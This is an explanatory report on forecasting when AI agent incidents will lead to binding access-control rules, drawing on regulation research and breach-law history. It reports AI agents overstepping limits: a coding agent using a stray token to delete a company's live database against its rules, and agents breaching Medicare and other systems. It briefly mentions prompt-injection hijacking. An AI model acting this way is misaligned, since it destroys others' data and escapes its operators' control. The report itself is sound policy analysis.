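# Forecasting when an AI agent incident will lead to mandatory access controls

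## What is being forecast, and what would count as an answer

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in software or in the world, with little human direction between steps. For example, an agent can log in to a mail server and send an email, while a chatbot only drafts one for a person to send. Agents need access to files, accounts, tools and networks to do this work, and in 2026 several used access that nobody had meant them to have. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google model got into the systems of three real companies during a security test, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. Some governments have begun to draft rules in response. Before forecasting when an incident will lead a government or an industry body to make limits on agents' access compulsory, we need to define the terms of the question,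 because almost all of them have more than one reasonable meaning.

### A deleted database

On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing, a coding agent deleted the production (live) database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to run their bookings. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a practice copy of the live system, when it ran into a problem with a credential, which a program presents to prove that it may act. It looked for another and found a token, a string of characters that a service issues to a program as a credential, in an unrelated file. The agent used the token to send the hosting company Railway a single command,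 which took nine seconds to delete the storage volume that held the live data and its backups.

Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and writes that PocketOS had no idea it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and confirms that the token had the widest access Railway offers, covering everything in the customer's account. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be restricted, while Abdelwahab says they could be limited to one project or environment, though the process for creating a token did not make it obvious which kind to pick. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token can be used but not which actions it allows. A token for the staging environment alone should have kept the agent away from live data, but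 no ordinary token on the list is limited to changing domain settings, which is all the original job required.

An agent's *permissions* are the data, accounts, tools and networks it can use, and the actions it can take with them. *Access control* is the technical check on those permissions. The *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary*, from the US government's Committee on National Security Systems, defines it as the process of granting or denying specific requests. Railway's access control worked in the sense that the token was valid and the server therefore carried out the request. The incident was a failure of *least privilege*, the principle that a user or program gets only the permissions its task requires.

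Cursor's own rules told the agent not to run destructive commands, and it ran one anyway. An instruction inside the agent works only if the agent follows it. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, contrasts such instructions with an allow-list, a short list of the systems, data and actions an agent may touch, which software outside the agent enforces. In the survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers that Zorz describes, 70% said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and only a quarter named defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls. (The article's commentary comes from an executive at a security vendor, but the figures fit the PocketOS case well enough.)

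Railway recovered the data and within days changed its system to delay every deletion by 48 hours, though no law required it to. A voluntary fix like this may prevent more damage than a law would, but it does not count here because the forecast is about mandatory rules.

### Two meanings of "mandatory access control"

Security engineers already use "mandatory access control" to mean something else. The US standards agency NIST defines it in its glossary entry *mandatory access control (MAC)* as a policy that a central authority sets and the owner of a resource cannot override. In the entry's military example, the officer who owns a document does not decide who holds a top-secret clearance and cannot downgrade the document to secret. MITRE's *Mandatory Access Control* adds that the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, enforces the policy.

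In the forecasting question, "mandatory" has its legal sense, meaning that someone outside the organisation compels it to control access. Engineers use the word for controls that individual users cannot change. A bank may choose to run mandatory access control in the engineers' sense when no law requires it. A statute might order every company to limit its agents' tokens but let each company's staff choose and change the limits, which an engineer would call discretionary. To avoid confusion, this report uses *access rule* for a binding rule on how an agent's permissions must be limited, approved or checked.

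### A test for each word

"Agent-caused" has to exclude two similar kinds of incident. In one, a thief uses an agent to break in, and the agent does what its user wants. In the other, an attacker hijacks somebody else's agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The Google case involved no attacker of either kind. According to Soares, the model found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test. The distinction matters for the forecast because the remedies differ. Least privilege limits the damage from a mistaken agent or a hijacked one, but it does little against a criminal who owns the agent and sets its permissions.

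The forecast needs a threshold of harm for what counts as an "incident". The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) classes the PocketOS deletion as an incident because it did direct harm, including a 30-hour outage. If the threshold were much lower, incidents would be so frequent that any rule adopted from now on would come after one. *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026) mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking into tens of thousands of agent-related breaches. But a high threshold, such as deaths or losses in the hundreds of millions, would exclude the breach behind Australia's plans for new AI rules, in which an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer, in June 2026. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare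 breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct implications minor and announced a new regulator at the same press conference.

"Mandatory" covers a statute, a regulation, a condition that a government attaches to its purchases, and a private contract that shuts a company out of a market if it refuses the controls. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a US bill of September 2026, is a borderline case. Congressman Mike Lawler's *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), a reposted Axios article, explains that NIST would write standards for deploying agents securely. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. For a company that depends on federal contracts, the standards would be mandatory in practice.

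Translation can also obscure whether a document is binding. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* covers a Chinese document of May 2026 and, within a few sentences, calls it a "regulatory framework", "blueprint", "rules", "guidelines" and "policy". Geopolitechs calls it a policy framework. Whether China already compels human oversight of agents depends on which term is accurate. A planned mandatory national standard on agent safety is a clearer case. SESEC's *SAC Approves Key Mandatory Standards involving Intelligent and Connected Vehicles* records that China's standards administration approved the project on 1 July 2026. The standard would be binding once finished, but MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) shows that it had yet to be written at the end of July.

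"Lead to", or "force" in stronger wordings, is the hardest term to judge. We can't observe 2026 without the incident, so we have to infer causation from documents. Two practical checks are whether an official document behind the rule names the incident as a reason, and whether a draft with the same provision existed before the incident became public.

Australia shows why one check is not enough. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the November 2026 package as the government's response to the Medicare breach, and ministers said much the same, so the package clearly passes the first check. Yet the Prime Minister of Australia's media release *AI in Australia's interests* had already promised national AI standards, with legislation expected early the following year. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*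 (2026) places that plan before 20 July, about two months before OpenAI told the government about the breach. The July version dealt mostly with data centres, including their power supply, water use and grid connection costs. So a law was coming anyway, on roughly the same timetable, but the breach appears to have added the security duties for AI developers. It therefore makes more sense to judge causation for each provision than for the whole act.

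Both checks can mislead. A minister who has already drafted a bill has good reason to cite a recent disaster, and a private draft may have existed even if none was published.

### Four kinds of rule, three dates

Politicians who promise "action on rogue AI" may mean any of four things, only one of which limits what an agent can access. The PocketOS deletion illustrates the difference.

| Kind of rule | What it demands | What it might have meant for PocketOS |
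|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | Disclosure of incidents, with nothing on how to prevent them | A notice to a regulator after the deletion |
| Liability rule | Payment or punishment for harm that an agent causes | A claim against one of the companies involved for the rental firms' losses |
| General duty to manage risk | Reasonable precautions, which the organisation chooses | A written risk assessment, and quite possibly the same token |
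| Access rule | Specified limits, approvals or checks on permissions | A token good only for domain settings, or human sign-off before any deletion |

Australia's plans include nearly every type of rule in the table. A reporting rule would require AI companies to notify the government rapidly of cybersecurity incidents. A suggested "failure to prevent" offence, which is a liability rule, would punish a developer that takes no reasonable steps to stop its model doing harm. The digital duty of care that the Attorney-General's Department lists among the government's priorities is a general duty. White also mentions required "security controls" in development and deployment, which could become an access rule or another general duty, depending on wording that parliament has not yet seen.

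Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that US Senator Josh Hawley put the case for liability as "if you break it, you pay for it". Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still found essential gaps in liability at the start of December, above all for model developers. Liu also describes a lawsuit over the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs want a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. Such an order would be a binding limit on access, but it would apply to only one company and would not specify how to build the limit. *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* (2026), an opinion article in Common Dreams, calls for enforceable limits on agents' authority and mandatory incident reporting as separate measures.

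Each rule also has three dates: when somebody formally proposes it, when the responsible body adopts it, and when organisations have to comply. The gaps between them can be long. The Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST a year after enactment to write the standards. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the standards might not exist until January 2028, and contractors would need to comply some time after that.

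### A sample question

*Between 5 December 2026 and 31 December 2028, will the national government of a G20 country, the European Union, or an industry body with members in at least ten countries adopt an access rule because of an agent-caused incident?*

The answer is Yes if all of these conditions hold:

1. An AI agent took a harmful action that no authorised person requested and no attacker steered. The agent's developer, the organisation running it, a court or a public authority has confirmed this publicly.
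2. The incident became public on or after 1 January 2026 and before the rule's adoption.
3. The agent entered another organisation's system without authorisation, or destroyed or exposed outsiders' data, or stopped a service for at least 24 hours, or caused losses of at least US$1 million, or injured or killed someone.
4. The rule binds a class of organisations, on pain of a penalty or exclusion from a market. Statutes, regulations, purchasing conditions and industry contracts qualify. Voluntary standards and orders against a single company do not.
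5. The rule requires permissions no wider than the agent's task needs, or human approval before listed kinds of action, or a check outside the agent that blocks whatever is not on an approved list. Duties to report, keep logs or assess risk are not enough, and neither is a government power to shut a model down.
6. The text names AI agents, or official guidance published with it applies it to them.
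7. An official document behind the rule gives the incident as a reason. If a draft with the same access provision was public before the incident was, an official document must also show that the incident changed the provision or brought it forward.
8. Adoption means signature into law, publication of a final regulation or standard, or issue of final contract terms. If the documents leave any condition unclear at the deadline, the answer is No.

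General security rules already require many organisations to control access to their systems, so without condition 6 almost any update to one of those rules would count.

A looser wording of the question would change the answer on the same facts. The answer to "Has an agent incident led a government to announce mandatory security requirements for AI companies?" is already Yes, because Australia did so on 10 November 2026. Under the eight conditions, the answer for the Australian package is No. The breach meets conditions 1 to 3, and the causal link probably qualifies too. But the measures were still proposals when the government announced them, with legislation expected in 2027, and it isn't yet clear whether they will include an access rule.

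### Base rates and lags

A *base rate* is how often an outcome has followed in comparable past cases. If 3 of 20 similar incidents led to an access rule, the base rate is 15%. Those 20 incidents are the *reference class*, and the base rate depends heavily on which incidents it includes. If the class is every agent breach that OpenAI and Anthropic may be investigating, the share that has produced a binding rule is close to zero. A class limited to agent breaches of a national government's health system may have only one member, which prompted a formal government plan within weeks. A class of disasters that people remember *because* a law followed them will have a base rate near 100% and be useless for forecasting.

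The *lag* is the time from an incident becoming public to a given stage of a rule, whether that is proposal, adoption or the compliance date. A forecast should state its starting point, because an incident may become public months after it happens. The Medicare breach happened in June, but OpenAI revealed it only in September, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The November announcement came about five months after the breach but less than seven weeks after that newspaper report of 25 September. Lags also make recent incidents hard to score, because a July 2026 breach that has led to no rule by December may still lead to one.

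Forecasters can handle that last problem with a *hazard rate*, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is 2% a month, any month that begins without an access rule has a 2% chance of bringing one, and the chance of getting one within two years is about 38%. The rate may jump after a bad incident and fall as attention moves elsewhere, so six quiet months tell a forecaster something about the rate and also leave less time in the forecast period.

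## Research on whether disasters lead to regulation

A serious incident may raise the hazard rate of a new rule, but a forecaster needs to know by how much and for how long. Political scientists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly by looking at floods, oil spills, reactor accidents and bank failures. They broadly agree on how a disaster can lead to a rule, but disagree a good deal on how often it does. The few who also count disasters that led to no rule find lower rates than the famous cases suggest.

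### How a disaster becomes a law

The economist Anthony Downs described the *issue-attention cycle* in a 1972 article, "Up and Down with Ecology". At first only specialists worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also confident that the government can fix the problem quickly. Interest declines once people learn what a fix would cost and who would have to pay. After that the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, although agencies set up at the height of the alarm tend to survive. If Downs is right, a law has to pass early, before the public understands the cost. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested the timing by comparing public concern with organisational activity in the US government. They found that activity in a policy area usually peaked at the same time as concern or immediately afterwards.

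John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* is more useful than Downs's work for understanding what the law would contain. Kingdon describes three streams that flow more or less independently. The *problem* stream holds the conditions that officials think they should address. The *policy* stream holds proposals, which civil servants, academics and lobbyists circulate and revise for years whether or not anyone in power is interested. The *politics* stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A law becomes possible when all three meet, which Kingdon calls a policy window. A disaster can open a window by forcing officials to notice a problem, and somebody who has pushed a proposal for years then presents it as the answer.

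Policy windows close quickly, and drafting a workable law from scratch is slow. Kingdon's theory therefore predicts that the law that passes will be one that had already been drafted, perhaps for a different problem. For forecasting an access rule on agents, looking for existing drafts that limit permissions may be more informative than guessing how bad the next incident will be.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that policy usually changes little because the officials, firms and specialists in a field share an understanding of it and make only small adjustments. Occasionally outsiders take an interest, the shared understanding breaks down and policy changes a lot at once. *Timescape of disaster risk governance in contemporary Japan* describes a history that fits this theory well. Japan's disaster law changed little between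 1965 and 1995, the year of the Kobe earthquake. Bursts of legislation came in 1995 and in 2011–2013, including more than fifteen related laws within two months of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. The theory implies that bursts should be large but that their timing is nearly impossible to predict. A hazard rate for new legislation averaged over the quiet decades would therefore have been far too low for Japan in the spring of 2011.

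Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster*, looked at the events themselves. A *focusing event* is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda, and Birkland compared four types: earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes and hurricanes are both nobody's fault, yet they led to different politics. As Mowl summarises the book, debate after earthquakes was mostly about preventing damage next time, and debate after hurricanes was mostly about relief money. Birkland's explanation is that a broad, cohesive coalition worked on earthquakes and had no equivalent for hurricanes. (In the later *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland notes that professionals know about the earthquake threat outside California much better than the public does, which is roughly Downs's opening stage.)

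Oil spills and reactor accidents also give people somebody to blame, so how people explain the cause matters. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. Public outrage ended what the description of Birkland's book calls a fourteen-year logjam, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The stalled drafts had dealt mainly with liability and compensation, while the requirement for double hulls on new tankers owed much more to the spill. Many rules similarly combine older drafts with reactions to a disaster.

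### Counting from the disasters

Most histories of regulation start from a rule and look back for the disaster behind it. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists many such pairs from the nineteenth century, including mining accidents and workplace safety rules, and railway accidents and compulsory safety equipment. The examples are sound, but they can't be used to calculate a base rate because the list omits accidents that didn't lead to new rules.

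Suppose a country has 200 serious incidents and adopts ten rules, each after a different incident. The forecast needs the chance that an incident leads to a rule, which is 5% in this example. A historian who studies only the ten rules may conclude that incidents cause rules, because every rule had an incident behind it.

Balleisen later edited *Policy Shock* (2017) with Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener. The contributors compare responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Starting from disasters rather than regulations removes part of the selection problem, though these are among the best-known disasters of the past half-century. The responses ranged from cosmetic measures that hid inaction, to stronger incentives and more transparency, to reorganised agencies and tighter standards. Only tighter standards resemble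 an access rule. In slides for a conference talk, Wiener (2014) answered "sometimes" to the question of whether crises spur regulatory change. The book's concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), describes its own examples as only "arguably" crisis-driven. Wiener also suggests that people judge a shock against the risk they are used to. If so, a steady run of minor agent breaches might make the next one less shocking.

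The best source for an actual count is *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?* (Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold, 2024). The researchers listed the major floods in Switzerland between 1848 and 2020, using fixed criteria for how rare and dangerous each flood was. A flood also had to hit at least five cantons or do more than 500 million Swiss francs of damage. Thirteen floods qualified. Using laws, official reports and histories, the researchers found that three of them, in 1868, 1987 and 2005, had helped bring about a basic change in flood policy, which gives a base rate of 23%.

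These were the three most expensive floods of the 13, each costing at least 1.27 billion francs in modern money. Deaths made less difference. The 1910 flood killed 27 people and led to minor legal revisions, while the 1987 flood killed eight and led to a new act in 1991. Newspapers and parliament paid unusual attention only to the 2005 flood. Before each of the three, an organised group already wanted the new policy, so a proposal was ready, as in Kingdon's model. The Swiss Forestry Association had been warning about deforestation before 1868, but the authorities had ignored it. Environmental groups had spent decades before 1987 arguing for a more natural approach to rivers. Even so, the engineering act that completed the first change came only in 1877, nine years after the 1868 flood.

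The 2005 case looks weaker than the other two. National guidelines had already adopted the new approach in 2001, and Glaus and colleagues exclude the floods of 1993, 1999 and 2000 partly because the key decision came before them. The 2005 flood might also fail the stricter causal test in the sample question, which would lower the share from three floods in 13 (23%) to two (15%). But a basic change of policy is a much stricter criterion than one new rule, so the share of floods that led to at least one binding rule must be higher than 23% if small revisions count.

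### How little ten incidents can show

A sample of 13 leaves a wide margin of error. Suppose that a researcher finds ten comparable agent incidents and that three of them led to access rules. The observed rate is 30%, but luck could easily have made it two or five. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this for small samples. With $p$ as the observed rate, $n$ as the number of incidents and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

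$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 10$, the interval is 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. Thirty rules from 100 incidents would narrow it to about 22% to 40%, but nobody has 100 comparable incidents. For the Swiss floods, the interval is about 8% to 50% using three out of 13, and about 4% to 42% using two out of 13.

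Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula wrongly treats incidents as independent draws from one pool. A government that has just passed a law after one flood has less reason to pass another after the next. This happened in Switzerland in 1876, when recent and pending legislation had largely met the demand. The intervals also don't account for uncertainty about whether findings on Swiss floods apply to AI agent incidents.

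### Does a worse disaster help?

Severity seems to matter both in Switzerland and in American towns and counties. Rosbach, in *Natural disasters must be unusual or deadly to prompt local climate policy*, describes research by Leanne Giordono, Hilary Boudet and Alexander Gard-Murray on 15 extreme weather events between 2012 and 2017. Communities adopted forward-looking policies only after events with many deaths or a presidential disaster declaration, and then only if there was also focused media coverage (in Democratic-leaning places) or experience of other unusual weather (in Republican-leaning places). Some communities changed nothing. Those that acted mostly built things like levees and tornado shelters to prevent a repeat of the same disaster, and the researchers found no local laws to cut carbon emissions.

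*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries and did not find that disasters led to more policy change. The countries' governments had scored their own progress on 22 disaster-reduction activities from 1 to 5. Average scores rose in 63 of the countries between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015, but they rose no more, and possibly a little less, in countries where disasters had been more frequent or severe than was normal for that country. The study used records of 10,976 disasters, though many of these date from before 2007 and serve only to establish what was normal for each country.

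This is the largest sample in the literature, but the measure of policy is crude. Japan's score did not change after 2011, even though it enacted more than fifteen related laws in two months. Many of those laws were about recovery, and a country that already rates itself highly has little room to improve on a five-point scale. Still, a score that doesn't change when a country passes that many laws would miss most of what this forecast is about. Nohrstedt and colleagues give good reason to doubt that disasters generally improve policy, but their data are much less useful for predicting whether a particular disaster will lead to a particular law.

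Disasters may even make some votes on regulation harder to win. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, studied how members of the US House of Representatives voted after five disasters: Love Canal, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez. According to UCLA's summary, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), Kahn compared votes on 15 bills that followed the disasters with votes on 380 environmental measures between 1973 and 2002. The average member was less likely to take the pro-environment side on the post-disaster bills than on others in the same year. Kahn's explanation is that committed environmentalists took the opportunity to propose stronger bills, which lost the support of moderates.

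After Love Canal, where residents lived beside an industrial waste dump, Congress created the Superfund clean-up programme, but Chernobyl barely affected American nuclear regulation. Kahn suggests that regulation grows least when there are few polluters or when fines and bad publicity can change their behaviour. By that reasoning, governments might settle for informal pressure on the handful of companies that develop leading AI models, but would be more likely to regulate the businesses that run agents because, like waste dumps, there are many of them.

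### Large breaches that led to no access rule

Some computer security incidents have also failed to lead to regulation. In late 2013 attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target. According to a Senate Commerce Committee staff report of March 2014, they used credentials stolen from a heating and refrigeration contractor, then moved from the systems the contractor needed to the ones that held card data. Senator Patrick Leahy had first introduced the Personal Data Privacy and Security Act, which would have required companies to run security programmes, in 2005. He reintroduced it in January 2014, but it did not pass.

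The 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax exposed data on about 147 million people. According to a House Oversight Committee staff report of December 2018, the attackers got in through a flaw that Equifax had failed to patch, found a file of unencrypted usernames and passwords, and used them to open 48 other databases. (The PocketOS agent similarly used a token from an unrelated file.) In May 2018 Congress made credit freezes free, which helps people stop strangers from borrowing in their names but doesn't restrict who can open a company's databases. In 2019 Equifax settled with federal and state authorities for at least $575 million and accepted security requirements, but these applied only to Equifax.

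Neither breach led Congress to require businesses in general to limit access to the data they hold. Both had huge numbers of victims and an obvious company to blame, and in Target's case a draft was ready, so an incident and a draft together are not enough. The obstacle was probably in Kingdon's politics stream, where retailers and banks disagreed about who should pay for breaches, and Congress could not settle whether a federal law should override state breach notification laws. Hand-picked cases, whether failures or successes, don't give a base rate, but these two failures do rule out one close to 100%.

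The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) added specific access control requirements to its rule for financial firms in 2021. Its authority to do so came from a law Congress passed in 1999, long before either breach.

### Rules that came before the harm

That law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, mainly let banks, insurers and securities firms combine. One section required regulators to set standards for protecting customers' records. A scandal that year over a bank that sold customer details to a telemarketer helped the Act's privacy provisions pass, but Congress was not responding to a major data theft. The FTC's original Safeguards Rule of 2002 left each firm to write its own security programme, so it was closer to a general duty than to an access rule.

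The HIPAA Security Rule, which covers American health records, requires technical controls that admit only authorised "persons or software programs". An AI agent that reads patient files is arguably already such a program. HIPAA, a 1996 health insurance law, was partly meant to move medical claims from paper to standard electronic forms, and Congress expected that electronic records would need protection. The final rule appeared in February 2003, and most organisations had until April 2005 to comply, almost nine years after Congress passed the law.

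In 1974 a group of biologists publicly asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, although the technique had not hurt anyone. After a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976. These set a level of laboratory containment for each type of experiment and prohibited some experiments. The guidelines were mandatory for researchers who took NIH money, so the agency could act without waiting for Congress.

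All three rules had to be attached to something else. Two were included in large bills that Congress wanted for other reasons, and the third was a condition of funding. Anticipatory rules on agents could be adopted in similar ways, for example as a section of an annual defence bill or as a purchasing condition. A forecaster who watches only for disasters and AI bills could easily miss them.

Every US banking crisis between 1927 and 2010 led to legislation, but most of the important banking laws in that period were passed without one. Roberta Romano's *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (2024) examines the 25 laws from that period that dealt specifically with banking, drawn from a government list of the most important US banking laws. Romano counts a law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during a banking crisis or within two years of the crisis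 ending. Ten of the 25 laws meet this definition, including at least one for each of the three banking crises that economists recognise in that period.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how much a crisis raises the hazard rate. The crisis periods, including the two extra years, cover about 21 of the 84 years and contain ten important laws, or 0.48 a year. The other 63 years contain 15, or 0.24 a year, so a banking crisis roughly doubled the rate. Some of the ten laws would surely have passed anyway, since the savings and loan crisis of 1984–1991 creates a ten-year window in which almost any banking law counts.

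The same definition undermines one of Romano's statistical tests. Romano reports that crisis-driven laws cluster in time far more than chance would allow, while other laws do not. But crisis-driven laws fall inside three short periods by definition, so they would cluster whatever caused them. A regression on all 25 laws is more convincing, and it also shows that laws were significantly more likely in crisis years.

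*Financial Crises and Legislation* (Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge, 2022) measures the importance of laws differently, by how often later documents cite them. It finds that crises explain the timing of major securities laws well and that of banking laws much less well. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), a history covering 1913 to 2020, argues more broadly that the timing of financial laws depends on fragile coalitions and many kinds of unpredictable events, of which crises are only one. Romano's data are consistent with that view, since they include 15 laws that passed without a crisis. It is less clear how far these findings apply to AI agents, because a banking crisis damages the whole economy for years and no agent incident so far has done nearly as much damage.

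### Few bills become law

Few bills introduced in Congress become law, so a bill's introduction is weak evidence that a law is coming. In the Congress of 2023–2024, members introduced roughly 16,000 bills, and 274 measures became public laws, under 2%. The rate for 2021–2022 was a little higher, at 362 laws from roughly 15,000 bills.

The true rate is somewhat higher than 2%, because leaders often copy the text of a small bill into a large one, and the small bill then counts as a failure. The average also includes many bills that their sponsors never expected to pass. A bill with support from both parties after a widely reported incident should do better than average, and Congress has more chances to act when there are several rival bills. But 2% is a sensible starting estimate for a single named bill such as the Stop Rogue AI Act. If that bill isn't enacted before the current Congress ends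 on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Is a rule made in a crisis a bad rule?

Romano's "iron law" also holds that crisis laws are usually flawed and very hard to remove. Legislators who want to keep their seats have to be seen to act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they adopt what *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* calls "off-the-rack solutions" and leave the difficult questions to agencies. Kingdon also describes these ready-made proposals and thinks they explain how anything passes at all, but Romano objects that many of them were designed for a different problem.

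Congress rarely finds time to reopen a law once it exists, and repealing a law is as hard as passing one because a repeal must go through the same many stages. Companies that have paid to comply may also come to like the rules. Romano quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then chief executive of Goldman Sachs, as saying that burdensome regulation worked as "a bit of a moat" around the bank's business. Large AI companies might come to see costly access rules in the same way.

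Romano proposes adding a sunset clause, or expiry date, to financial laws passed in a crisis, so that Congress would have to review them after the panic had passed (The Regulatory Review, *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation*, 2013). The article quotes Romano's argument that Congress moves fastest "precisely when greater deliberateness is called for". The proposal draws on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, whose effects economists still dispute, and on the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US response to the financial crisis of 2007–2010.

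John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, defends crisis legislation in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He argues that banks are few, rich and permanently organised, while the many people who benefit from regulating them are mostly not following the issue. Only a crash gives the public comparable influence, so reformers who wait for calmer times will get nothing. Coffee expects enforcement to weaken anyway as memories fade, and on this view an expiry date on the law would let the industry win when nobody else is watching.

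Romano's 15 other laws refute Coffee's claim, at least for banking, if the claim is that important financial laws pass only after a crisis. A narrower version holds up better, that Congress can legislate on banks without a crisis but may need one to impose something banks strongly oppose. Romano finds that crisis laws contain more regulation and lead to more of it afterwards, although one of the three crises had much less effect than the others, and that laws from calmer times occasionally loosen the rules. The prospects for access rules therefore depend partly on the attitude of AI companies and their business customers. A limit they accept might pass with little attention as part of another bill, as the HIPAA mandate did, while one they resist may pass only after a catastrophe.

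The record on repeal is also mixed. In May 2018, Congress passed an act that made credit freezes free but also exempted many mid-sized banks from the stricter supervision that Dodd-Frank had imposed eight years earlier. The NIH began to relax its DNA guidelines in 1978, within three years of issuing them, once biologists had better evidence about the risks. It could do so without a vote in Congress because the guidelines were conditions on its own funding. An agency that limits AI agents' permissions through purchasing conditions could likewise revise them without a vote.

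## Case study: data breaches and notification laws

Congress passed no general data security law after the Target and Equifax breaches, but by then almost every state had a *data breach notification law*, which requires an organisation to tell people when it loses control of their personal data. California passed the first of these reporting rules in 2002, a few months after someone broke into a computer system that held state employees' payroll records. Massachusetts later went further and adopted an access rule after a different breach. Comparing the two states shows how long each kind of rule took to adopt and how much the incidents contributed.

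### A draft that needed a breach

The law began as a late addition to a website privacy bill, according to a talk by Joe Simitian printed in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Security Breach Notification Six Years Later* (2009). In February 2002 Simitian, then a first-term member of the California State Assembly, was preparing AB 2297, which would make websites post a privacy policy and keep to it. Less than 48 hours before the deadline for new bills, he asked two privacy lawyers whether he should add anything. Deirdre Mulligan suggested a duty to tell people about security breaches. Chris Kelly expected heavy resistance but thought the clause would at least be "a bargaining chip" to give away later, and Simitian included it.

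On 5 April 2002, intruders broke into a database at California's Teale Data Center that held the names, Social Security numbers and payroll deductions of about 265,000 state workers. The intrusion went unnoticed until 7 May, and the state didn't tell its employees until 21 May. The Los Angeles Times' *Hackers Break Into State Personnel Computers* reported that Governor Gray Davis was a potential victim. All 120 state legislators were also potential victims, and they got the same late form letter as other state workers.

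Joe Simitian's office had already listed breach notification among AB 2297's requirements in a press release on 6 May, the day before the intrusion was discovered, so the intrusion did not prompt the bill. By Simitian's later account, the bill passed the Assembly at the end of May with 41 votes, the bare minimum. Insurance Journal (2002) also gives 41, while a release from Simitian's office (2002) gives 42. Newspapers had been covering the breach for about a week by the time of the vote, so publicity alone had not won over many members.

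In early June Senator Steve Peace, who chaired the Senate's privacy committee, held a hearing on the intrusion and decided to legislate. Peace and Simitian agreed to take the breach clause out of AB 2297 and put identical text into two other bills. Simitian used AB 700, an abandoned bill about digital signatures, and Peace used SB 1386.

According to Simitian, Peace gutted an existing bill, SB 1386, to make room for the new text, probably when the Assembly first amended it on 6 June. This makes the official record misleading. According to Plural Policy's *SB 1386* (2002), Peace introduced the bill on 12 February and the Senate passed it 32–0 on 11 April. That was almost a month before anyone knew about the intrusion, so the dates make it look as if the Senate had approved breach notification in advance.

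The bill then moved quickly. The Assembly passed it 78–0 on 26 August, the Senate agreed 39–0 four days later, and Davis signed it on 25 September, four months after the breach became public. Organisations had to comply from 1 July 2003, about thirteen months after the first news reports.

Comparing the breach clause with the rest of AB 2297, the bill where it started, gives a rough idea of how much the intrusion mattered. Both proposals had the same sponsor. The privacy-policy half also reached Davis in 2002, but he vetoed it, according to *AB 2297* from Joe Simitian's office. Plural Policy's *AB 68* (2003) shows that a successor narrowly passed its last Assembly vote, 42–32, and became law in October 2003. The breach clause, which had an incident behind it, passed unanimously and a year sooner. This is a single pair, and the breach clause also bound state agencies, which made it easier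 for Republicans to support. Still, the intrusion probably rescued a clause that Simitian might otherwise have traded away.

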